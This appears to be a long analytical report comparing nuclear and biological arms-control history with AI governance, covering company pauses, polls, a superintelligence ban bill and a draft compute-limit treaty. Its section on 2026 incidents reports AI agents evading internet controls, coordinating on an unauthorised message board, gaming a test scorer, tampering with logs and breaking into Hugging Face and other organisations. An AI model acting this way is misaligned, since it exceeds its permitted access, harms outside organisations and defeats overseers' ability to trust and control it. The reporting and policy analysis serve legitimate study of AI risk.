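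In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr tried to persuade Roosevelt and Churchill to approach Stalin about international control of atomic energy before the bomb was ready. Churchill rejected the idea and wanted Bohr watched in case he leaked secrets to the Russians. After the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the American government took up a similar plan.

The physicist Robert Oppenheimer did much of the thinking behind the first version, the Acheson–Lilienthal report of March 1946. A plant that makes fuel for reactors can also make material for bombs, so inspectors would have to guess the intentions of the people running it, in countries with strong reasons to mislead them. The report therefore proposed that an international authority should own the uranium mines and run all the dangerous plants itself. Anyone else who mined uranium or refined it for bombs would break the agreement, whatever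 purpose they claimed. The authority would also spread its plants among several countries, so that if one government seized those on its territory, the others would have some warning and plants of their own.

Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had chosen to represent the United States, presented a revised plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. He added swift punishment for violators and insisted that no country could veto it. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the system of control was working.

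Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. All countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy any they had within three months, then work out the means of control. He also refused to give up the veto. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could go no further without Soviet consent.

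### Why the Soviet Union refused

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that compare AI with nuclear technology. One of them, by Boudreaux and colleagues, concludes that the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. That view was reasonable, because during the transition the United States would have kept its bombs while the Soviet Union opened its territory and stopped its own work. Even afterwards, only the Americans would have known from experience how to build a bomb. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to get one, and he may well have refused any plan that stopped him.

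The Soviet proposal was no more attractive to Americans, because it asked them to destroy their atomic bombs while relying on a promise from one of the most secretive states in the world. In a world without atomic weapons, a country that secretly made even a few could have threatened all the others, so there was much to gain from cheating. Inspectors on the ground would have had a fair chance of finding the large mines and factories needed to make bombs, but without inspectors the chance was poor. In 1949, American intelligence thought the first Soviet bomb would most probably come in 1953. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1949, and the United States found out only when an aircraft later picked up radioactive dust.

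Hatz also describes a study by Zaidi and Dafoe, who see the years from 1944 to 1951 as a rare period when great powers seriously discussed avoiding an arms race. In their view, the atomic bomb's spectacular effect and the sense of crisis made people willing to consider ideas that would normally have seemed naive. They blame the failure of these discussions on growing hostility between the United States and the Soviet Union, worries about sovereignty, too much secrecy and political manoeuvring in Washington.

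They are right that the official American proposal was extraordinarily radical. The United States offered to hand the most powerful weapon in history to an international body, and it is hard to imagine it doing so without Hiroshima. But Hiroshima had also made Stalin want the bomb more urgently. A disaster that shows how powerful a weapon is can persuade one government to propose international control and its rival to catch up, and the proposal is useless unless the rival agrees to it.

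Boudreaux and colleagues contrast the Baruch Plan with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which became possible once the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. They conclude that rivals will not think an agreement fair if it locks in one country's lead. The treaty complicates this conclusion because it let five countries keep their weapons and barred other members from acquiring them, yet nearly every state has joined. Most of those states had never been close to a bomb, and many were safer if their neighbours didn't get one either. An unequal bargain can succeed when the countries it disadvantages gain something else from it, but the Soviet Union saw no such gain in the Baruch Plan in 1946.

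### Biological weapons: a treaty without inspectors

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and confine its research to defence. A few months later he extended the decision to toxins, the poisons that living things produce. Bill Joy cited this decision as a precedent for relinquishment. The American programme had run since the Second World War, and large trials over the Pacific in the 1960s had suggested that the weapons would work. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the option of replying in kind to a germ attack.

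Nixon did not need biological weapons, because he could respond to an attack with nuclear weapons. Germs act slowly, depend on the wind and can infect the side that uses them. They were also much cheaper than nuclear weapons and, as Joy noted, easy for others to copy. The United States gave up weapons of modest value to itself in the hope that others would not acquire them.

The Biological Weapons Convention, the first treaty to ban a whole class of weapons, followed in 1972 and came into force in 1975. Members may not develop, produce or keep germs or toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. This wording permits vaccines and medical research, but a violation may therefore depend on what people intend to do with a fermenter. Proposals to limit AI face a similar difficulty.

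The convention has no inspectors. The Soviet Union would not accept them, and Western governments doubted that inspectors could tell a weapons plant from a vaccine factory. Western governments were willing to sign anyway because they thought the weapons had little military value. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

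The Soviet Union was one of the three countries that looked after the Biological Weapons Convention, but it expanded its weapons programme almost as soon as it had signed. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug and vaccine business. Biopreparat and the army's laboratories together employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox and tried to make bacteria resistant to antibiotics. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who moved to the United States in 1992, said that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too.

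### The accident at Sverdlovsk

On 2 April 1979 a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals, released anthrax spores into the air. At least 66 people died. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. The American government publicly questioned that explanation in 1980 but could not disprove it. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had campaigned for the American renunciation, at first found the Soviet account plausible.

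In 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the military was responsible. Meselson then took a team to the city, interviewed the victims' families and mapped where each victim had been on the day of the release. Nearly all of them had been in a narrow strip running south from the laboratory, and weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction. The team thought the spores might have weighed less than a gram in total.

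Disasters do not always turn people against a technology. At Sverdlovsk, a banned technology killed dozens of the government's own citizens, and the weapons programme still grew. The authorities confiscated medical records, kept the cause secret and built a larger anthrax plant in Kazakhstan. People cannot demand a ban if they do not know what happened. An accident inside a secret programme may therefore frighten only the few officials who could stop it, and they may prefer to carry on.

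Vladimir Pasechnik, who had run a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, exposed the wider programme when he defected to Britain in 1989, seventeen years after the Soviet Union had signed the convention. Even then the penalty was light, as the British and American governments pressed the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, mostly in private to avoid weakening him at home. Yeltsin ordered an end to the offensive work in 1992, but the United States has since accused Russia of maintaining an offensive programme. Negotiators spent years on a system of inspections for the convention until the United States rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that it would expose commercial and defence secrets without catching cheats.

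The Soviet Union gained surprisingly little from cheating. It could already destroy American cities with missiles, and its biological weapons never won it a victory or a concession. The Americans didn't restart their own offensive programme after learning of the violation, since their reasons for ending it still applied. Their restraint survived large-scale cheating because biological weapons added so little to the arsenal they already had. Restraint would be much harder with a technology that could make a cheating rival richer and stronger every year the cheating went undiscovered, as many people expect advanced AI to do.

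### States that gave up the bomb

If competition always forced governments to acquire the best available weapon, many more of them would have nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have them in the 1970s. Nine countries have them today, so most of the programmes on Maas's list ended without a lasting arsenal. Some of the governments behind them only studied the idea, and others got much further.

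Sweden, which was neutral and close to the Soviet Union, researched a nuclear bomb for years before abandoning the idea in the 1960s. South Korea stopped its own work in the 1970s under pressure from the United States, which had troops there to defend it. Taiwan began again after promising to stop, and in 1988 the deputy director of its nuclear institute defected with evidence for the Americans, who made Taiwan shut down the reactor involved. The United States had unusual power over South Korea and Taiwan if they cheated, because it could withdraw the protection that made going without a bomb tolerable.

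Argentina and Brazil, longtime rivals, reached a bargain with less outside help. Both had been enriching uranium outside international inspection, and each worried about the other. After both countries returned to civilian rule in the 1980s, their presidents visited each other's nuclear sites, and in 1991 the two countries set up a joint agency that sends Argentine inspectors to Brazilian plants and Brazilian inspectors to Argentine ones. Neither country had a bomb yet, so neither had to disarm first, whereas Gromyko's proposal would have required the Americans to do so.

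South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and then dismantled them. It secretly built six and took them apart around 1990, as the Cold War, the fighting in Angola and white rule were coming to an end. The government announced this in 1993, and international inspectors then compared production records with the remaining uranium to check that none was missing.

These decisions show that a state that feels threatened can still choose not to have the most powerful weapon available. But many of the states that held back relied on an ally that had it. South Korea's restraint depended on American nuclear weapons, so it offers little guidance on how everyone could do without them. Governments also used force where persuasion failed, as when Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981.

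Later events have made the bargain less attractive to states that might consider it. Ukraine inherited thousands of Soviet warheads in 1991, though Moscow kept the means of launching them. Ukraine gave them up in return for assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain that they would respect its borders, but Russia invaded in 2014 and again in 2022. Libya surrendered its nuclear equipment in 2003, and in 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow its ruler, Muammar Gaddafi. North Korea, which had left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and, in 2006, tested its first bomb, cited Libya as a reason to keep its weapons.

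## The AI incidents of 2026 and the pauses that followed

The rivals in frontier AI are mostly companies, and in 2026 some of their experiments went wrong in public. AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, broke into other organisations' computers during testing by their makers. The usual story of a civilisation giving up thinking machines begins with a failed experiment of this kind, so the response to these incidents is the most direct evidence so far of how realistic the story's later steps are.

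### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models with their usual safeguards reduced. OpenAI acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the models had got round the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They had compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and of the systems at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. A powerful research model that OpenAI had never released was mainly responsible.

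OpenAI then let in three outside investigators. Two came from METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to keep such systems under control. They spent six days at the company and published their findings in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). In a summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) explains that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work separately, had used an unauthorised message board. Within four hours they had found a way to cheat that worked throughout the test. They then spent days trying to make the automatic scorer accept it, and tried to tamper with the logs. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

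People disagree about what the agents were trying to do. According to Fortune (2026), they were searching Hugging Face's data for answers to the test. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, thought the agent he studied "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved rather cautiously. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scorer worked. On either explanation, the agents attacked Hugging Face to get a better score, and nobody had ordered them to attack.

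The attack caused no known injuries, but nobody had to argue about whether AI was involved, because OpenAI identified its own agents and published a long report on them.

OpenAI had also missed earlier signs. The behaviour had appeared in its research systems more than two months before the break-in, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that models had already been exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the outside investigators could say little about this period because OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July.

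Other companies had this problem too. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests going back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that a malicious software package published by one of the models ran on 15 systems. METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents.

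### What OpenAI stopped, and for how long

OpenAI paused training twice. In August it announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward, for two weeks on models it was preparing to release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, and six days later it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model at the time.

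The second pause was broader. OpenAI halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model exploited a configuration error in September and gained limited access to the internet. It resumed on 1 October, after 11 days (ANI, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems. Some reached the live internet, and engineers then fixed the flaws those agents had used.

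OpenAI was using more AI for defence, and its agents were probably the best tool available. But to establish that it was safe to continue, the company was relying on the same technology that had caused the trouble.

OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened. From then on, frontier models would train without internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*.

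OpenAI also cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns and postponed its plans to sell shares to the public, according to Pointer (2026), in *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*. Internal tests had shown that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits. Of everything OpenAI did in 2026, the cancellation comes closest to technological restraint in the strict sense, since the model existed and customers would presumably have paid for it. But OpenAI withheld only one model, at least for a time, because of a fault in it, and did not withdraw GPT-6 Astra.

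### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic's first response was narrower. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a post of 31 August, the company said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations. It had also paused, for several weeks, its riskier training environments, which are simulated settings where models practise tasks.

In its longest halt, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model from November to January, by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from a huge body of text and other data. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, revealed the delay on 30 November, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's behaviour and to prevent theft of its weights, the numbers that make up the trained system.

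Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if the work was not good enough by January. He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which reports these remarks, adds that Anthropic was holding back general releases of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse.

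If Amodei is right about the cause, the delay is weak evidence that failed experiments lead to restraint, but better evidence that a company will sometimes give up time in a race as a precaution. *Same Song, New Ticker*, an article in the newsletter Tech Trenches, doubts even that, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see the day training starts. It still accepts that Anthropic delayed something, because the company's October prospectus told investors about a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there could have led to legal trouble.

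That is a sensible reason to believe in the delay, but competitors that can't verify the delay have little reason to match it.

### Amodei's plan to slow down without stopping

Amodei had started the public argument about pace on 12 September with his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he called for AI to progress slowly enough for safety work to keep up. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment to let independent evaluators work inside the company. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also endorsed the essay.

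*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives more detail on what a law should require. Companies would have to assess the risks before training an advanced model or using it internally. Independent testers would examine the model, and the government could block it. Evaluators inside each company would have access similar to an employee's. Companies would also have to meet safety thresholds before going further.

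He also wanted companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI with less and less human involvement. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, with an exemption for safety work.

Amodei thinks that stopping or pausing frontier AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable" (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, 2026). He argues that authoritarian states must not build frontier AI first, that its benefits are great and that companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

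Olle Häggström, a mathematician who wants the AI race to stop, found the 14 days almost laughable. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he compares the industry to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who needs to stop, and Amodei's offer to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. Häggström supposes that six more generations of Claude, Anthropic's model, might separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the most dangerous capabilities, in which case six 14-day waits would add only 84 days.

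The argument is persuasive if nobody knows how to make such systems safe, because a short delay then only postpones the danger. It is weaker if the systems have known faults that engineers can repair in a few weeks. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Amodei has to assume something like the second case. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he argues that Anthropic can justify its strategy only if competent work and moderate caution can make the risk acceptable, and he doubts that they can.

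### The White House accord

President Trump refused to slow AI down because he feared that China would gain an advantage, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). He called warnings about AI a "hoax" and resisted rules that the heads of some of the largest AI companies were themselves requesting.

On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord at the White House. Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes the accord's provisions for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary, nobody can enforce it in court, and it does not require anyone to pause.

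The administration had also ruled out compulsory licensing of new models in Executive Order 14409, as The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026) notes. But after Trump met President Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents with China and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Talking about accidents may make it easier for the two governments to agree on limits later, although the American and Soviet governments discussed controlling atomic energy at length in 1946 without either giving anything up.

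### Releases and investment continued

Companies released new models throughout this period. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's first essay, and two more models on 9 November. Google released four versions of Gemini 4 between mid-October and 18 November. Google was therefore still launching products after the date when Anthropic had originally planned to start its next model, much as Waymo kept its taxis running after Cruise lost its permits.

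Investors did not pull back either. Reuters' *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation* (2026) relayed a report that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion in new funding at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, 64% higher than its $852 billion valuation in March, before the break-in. Axios, citing unnamed sources, put the company's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion in late September. That figure is uncertain, but nothing suggests that customers left in large numbers.

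Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November. On the day Amodei disclosed the six-week training delay, its share price rose by about 7%. Investors did not regard the delay as a disaster, but Tech Trenches cautions that the rise doesn't prove they liked it, because index funds had to buy the shares that day for an unrelated reason.

### American opinion before and after July

Americans were already worried about AI. In a January Fox News poll, 59% said it was moving too quickly, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*. In a March Quinnipiac University poll, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from a year earlier, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). Quinnipiac University (2026) also found that 74% thought the government was not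 doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69%. In a May Economist/YouGov poll, 71% said AI was developing too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026).

The figure was 64% in a late-September poll reported in Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). A different pollster ran that survey, so the result doesn't mean that the incidents reassured people, but it does make it hard to claim that the break-in transformed opinion. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) gives some evidence of a smaller effect. In the September poll it covers, 53% of Democrats called the risks very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans.

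The wording of a question also affects survey results. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys and finds that many people choose a neutral answer when offered one. In a Pew Research Center survey, 37% chose the neutral answer, while 52% were more concerned than excited and only 9% were more excited than concerned. All five surveys found more negative than positive views of AI.

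People seem to have connected AI with hacking. In October, 73% of Americans polled saw a high risk of AI breaking into secure computer systems and 33% saw a high risk of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. In the same poll, 57% called AI bad for society, yet half said it was good for them personally. Many Americans who think AI is bad for society would notice if it disappeared, unlike Germans who opposed nuclear power, who could buy the same electricity from another source.

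CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that, in a mid-September poll, Americans wanted to slow AI's development but not stop it. This is close to Amodei's position and far from the mood of a Butlerian Jihad. People might answer differently after an incident that killed someone.

### A bill to ban superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in late September. It would permanently outlaw any AI that exceeds human cognitive ability across most fields or could destroy or disempower humanity.

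The bill would also pause work on other advanced systems, which it generally defines as those trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Nobody could train or modify such a system, or deploy an unreleased one, until a new federal department had its staff and safety rules in place. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison.

The pause has a measurable limit, like Erewhon's ban, but the permanent ban is closer to the commandment in *Dune*, because somebody has to judge what counts as superior to a human mind. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* raises the same difficulty, since regulators would have to decide when improvements across many abilities had gone too far.

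Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind. But Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, gave it little chance of passing the Republican-controlled Congress. Both versions were still in committee after the November elections.

*Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in those elections. Representative Yassamin Ansari then urged her party to make a pause and a ban its first priority, and Sanders plans to revive the bill in January. The bill's prospects have improved, but Trump could veto it, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. It is also unclear how many Democrats support a ban rather than ordinary regulation.

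Voters did restrict part of the industry directly. Landes reports that about 33 of some 45 local measures on data centres passed in November. The campaigns were mostly about electricity bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure. Enough of these votes could slow AI by making computing power scarcer, even though few voters were trying to prevent superintelligence.

### Growing restraint, or repairs

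These events support two different readings. The hopeful reading is that the industry is learning to hold back. OpenAI's September pause covered more of its work than the August one and followed a much smaller incident. Anthropic then delayed a model without waiting for an accident, and said it had already given up much of its lead by holding back another model, Mythos, from February to June. Chief executives who used to compete on speed were asking Congress to limit how fast companies could develop AI.

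The other reading is that the companies stopped to repair faults so that they could carry on. The *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) sets out OpenAI's plan for tighter security, closer monitoring, better training and faster responses to incidents. These measures are all worth having, and all are based on the assumption that OpenAI will keep building more capable models. OpenAI restarted training once it was satisfied with the repairs, and Anthropic intends to do the same. The biologists at Asilomar likewise replaced their pause with safety rules.

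The second reading fits the companies' behaviour better. They halted particular activities for days or weeks, and each company decides for itself when to resume. None of the halts required a competitor to stop. The hopeful reading is more plausible for Congress and the public, who have less to lose from a long halt, but so far Congress has produced only a bill and the public has only expressed worry in polls.

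A short pause can still become a longer one, as Germany's three-month suspension did after Fukushima. But Germany already had an agreed timetable for closing its nuclear plants and a government able to enforce it. The United States has a draft law that its president opposes, and AI companies there plan to resume training in January.

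## Proposals for an enforced halt to advanced AI

An enforced halt, unlike the company pauses of 2026, would need rules that apply to every developer and inspectors who could catch violators. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, published a draft treaty that shows what this might involve.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a treaty to stop anyone from building superintelligence until people know how to do it safely, which they think could take decades. The treaty defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

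### What the draft treaty would forbid

The United States and China would lead a coalition of countries and be the first members of its governing council. A technical body would run the inspections and adjust the limits, but either country could veto its decisions.

The central rule would prohibit training a new model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>, developers would have to show the technical body their code and data in advance, use only approved methods and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Below 10<sup>22</sup>, training would be unrestricted. A separate limit of 10<sup>23</sup> would stop people from greatly improving existing models.

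The treaty's main limit on training compute is a tenth of the one in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the best in the world in 2025, took about three times as much compute as the treaty would permit. Like Butler's 271-year rule, a compute limit is easy to apply. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it.

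Inspectors can't enforce the limit on computers they don't know about, so each country would have to find every cluster of AI chips more powerful than sixteen H100s, a common Nvidia model, and bring it into a declared and monitored site within 120 days. Owners would keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. A cluster of that size would need about a week to perform 10<sup>22</sup> operations and about two years to perform 10<sup>24</sup>.

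Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably locate sites with 10,000 chips, but are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. New chips would be easier to track, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips and the Dutch company ASML makes all the most advanced machines for printing them. Inspectors would follow each AI chip from the factory to a declared site, and countries outside the treaty would normally get none.

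Inspectors could install cameras at the declared sites, measure power use and rerun samples of the work. They could also require slow connections between chips, because chips exchange far more data when training a model than when running a finished one. If inspectors still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

The treaty would also forbid some research, including work to make general-purpose AI more capable, train it more cheaply or design better AI chips. Governments would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work. Whistleblowers and their families could get asylum abroad, which would make it less risky for scientists to blow the whistle, as Bill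 Joy thought relinquishment would require.

People could still use existing chatbots, and factories could still make AI chips. Researchers could develop specialised systems for purposes such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and self-driving cars, and the technical body could let some of these exceed the compute limit. The ban is much narrower than the one in *Dune*, because it lets people keep running today's thinking machines and forbids them to build more powerful ones.

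### Inspections that a superpower could block

Any member could request a surprise inspection of a suspicious site, and the host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. But the council would first have to approve the inspection unanimously, and the United States and China would both sit on it, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. The Soviet Union could have used its UN veto in much the same way to block action over its secret biological weapons.

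A refusal would look suspicious, and the draft provides other safeguards besides the council. It assumes that both superpowers will keep spying on each other, and it requires the technical body to share everything it learns with them. It also permits "protective actions" against anyone who seems to be building superintelligence, including countries that never signed. A government would normally try sanctions first, but it could then sabotage computers, seize chips or bomb a data centre.

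These powers might work against a small country, but an attack on the United States or China could start a war between nuclear-armed states. For these two countries, which matter most, the treaty would depend mainly on each believing that it could detect cheating early enough to restart its own programme.

### Why a fixed limit weakens

A compute limit also becomes less effective as researchers find more efficient ways to train AI. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen about threefold each year. Suppose a model trained with 10<sup>25</sup> operations is dangerous. At that rate, developers could match it after *t* years with 10<sup>25</sup> ÷ 3<sup>t</sup> operations. The table also shows how many operations they would need if the requirement fell sixfold each year, and how long training would take on sixteen H100s, the largest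 cluster the treaty would leave unmonitored.

| Years of progress | Compute needed (threefold a year) | Time on sixteen H100s | Compute needed (sixfold a year) | Time on sixteen H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10<sup>25</sup> | 20 years | 10<sup>25</sup> | 20 years |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 30 days | 1.3 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 23 hours |
| 10 | 1.7 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 3 hours | 1.7 × 10<sup>17</sup> | 10 seconds |

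At the threefold rate, a fixed limit of 10<sup>24</sup> would allow developers to train the dangerous model, with permission, after just over two years. After a little more than six years, the computation needed to train it would fall below 10<sup>22</sup>, and they could train it without telling anyone. At the sixfold rate, these periods would be about fifteen months and a little under four years.

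The figures for the tenth year are uncertain because nobody knows whether the trend could continue that long. Progress is also uneven. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind modern chatbots, alone reduced the computing power needed sevenfold, equal to nearly two years' progress at the usual rate. Still, governments couldn't solve the problem just by lowering the limit every year, because they would eventually have to monitor ordinary home computers.

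This is why the draft restricts research as well as chips. If the restriction worked, the requirement would stop falling and the limit would remain effective. But inspectors would find research harder to police than data centres. Scher and colleagues admit that a few people with ordinary computers might be able to develop a new approach to AI, and a government that wanted to cheat could hire them.

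### How governments could lose the option

In August 2026 Peter Barnett, who helped write the draft treaty, published *The Closing Window*, on how governments could lose the ability to impose a halt. (He is not the Barnett who co-founded Mechanize.) He sorts the possible causes into four groups. Governments could lose track of the chips, compute limits could stop working, somebody could train a catastrophically dangerous model before the limits took effect, or politics could make restraint too difficult.

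The third possibility would change what inspectors have to monitor. A company may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a frontier model, but it can run the finished model on only a few. Inspectors can therefore concentrate on large clusters until a dangerous model exists, but after that they would have to watch every small cluster that might be running a copy.

Deleting the model would not solve this, because nobody knows how to prove to a rival that every copy is gone. Developers routinely make many copies during training, and the largest publicly downloadable models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on a cheap disk.

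Barnett also judges how easily governments could undo each change. He considers it almost impossible to reverse progress in algorithms or the creation of a dangerous model, and difficult to recover chips once they have spread widely. He thinks governments could more easily reverse their own refusal to accept inspections or reduce the influence of AI companies. If he is right, the politics could improve while a government waits, but other problems would become permanent. He doesn't think all the political obstacles are temporary, though, since people may come to depend on AI at work and in their private lives.

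These ratings are one researcher's judgements, and he already favours being able to stop AI. But most of his recommendations are useful to a government that hasn't decided whether to stop it. He wants governments to record where AI chips are, build tamper-resistant location trackers into new ones and encourage small customers to rent computing power instead of buying chips. He also wants American and Chinese officials to start exchanging information about their data centres and AI systems.

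### How long a rival has to respond

Even a treaty with good inspections would fail if a country discovered cheating too late to respond. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, works out how much time the country might have.

Gan imagines a leading country and a follower six months behind. Both agree to stop making their AI more capable for three years while they continue safety research. If the follower starts cheating immediately, it needs twelve months to catch up. Its progress slows because it makes about four fifths of its early gains by picking up ideas from the leader, and has less to pick up as it gets closer.

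In the model, both countries keep adding chips during the halt, so their computing power doubles every six months. A follower that starts cheating later therefore catches up faster, taking 8.6 months if it starts after one year and 5.7 months if it starts after two. The leader seems as far ahead as ever, but it has less than half the time to respond.

Gan then asks whether both governments would still pay for enough inspection. He assigns each country a value of 2.5 if both keep the agreement, 3.2 if it cheats successfully, and 1.0 if the other side catches it in time and the race resumes. Cheating therefore gains a country 0.7 if it succeeds and loses it 1.5 if it is caught in time. Under the rule that applied to earlier arms treaties, cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of discovery reaches about 32% (0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 1.5)).

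Inspectors have to achieve that 32% before the follower catches up. The less time they have, the harder they must search, which costs more. Once they have less than about 6.9 months, inspections cost each country more than the 1.5 units it gains by avoiding a race. In Gan's main example, this happens after 18.9 months, about halfway through the planned halt.

That date changes a lot depending on the assumptions. If inspections cost half as much, the agreement can last 31.8 months, and if they cost twice as much, it can't begin. If the leader needs two months to restart its programme, the limit falls to 10.9 months. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader but is still six months behind, it catches up in 4.4 months, and no agreement is possible at the original cost of inspection. But if the two countries also commit to equal safety research and can check each other's work,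 the agreement can last 25.5 months.

Gan chose the values behind these dates for illustration and says that no evidence guides some of them, so the dates are not forecasts. He also treats any overtaking as a serious loss. Yet in his main example, a leader that waits out the full three years while the follower cheats still reaches the most advanced level first, because its research is so much faster. A 32% chance of discovery would also leave a cheat with about two chances in three of success. That risk might deter a government that weighs the odds as Gan assumes, but not a reckless one.

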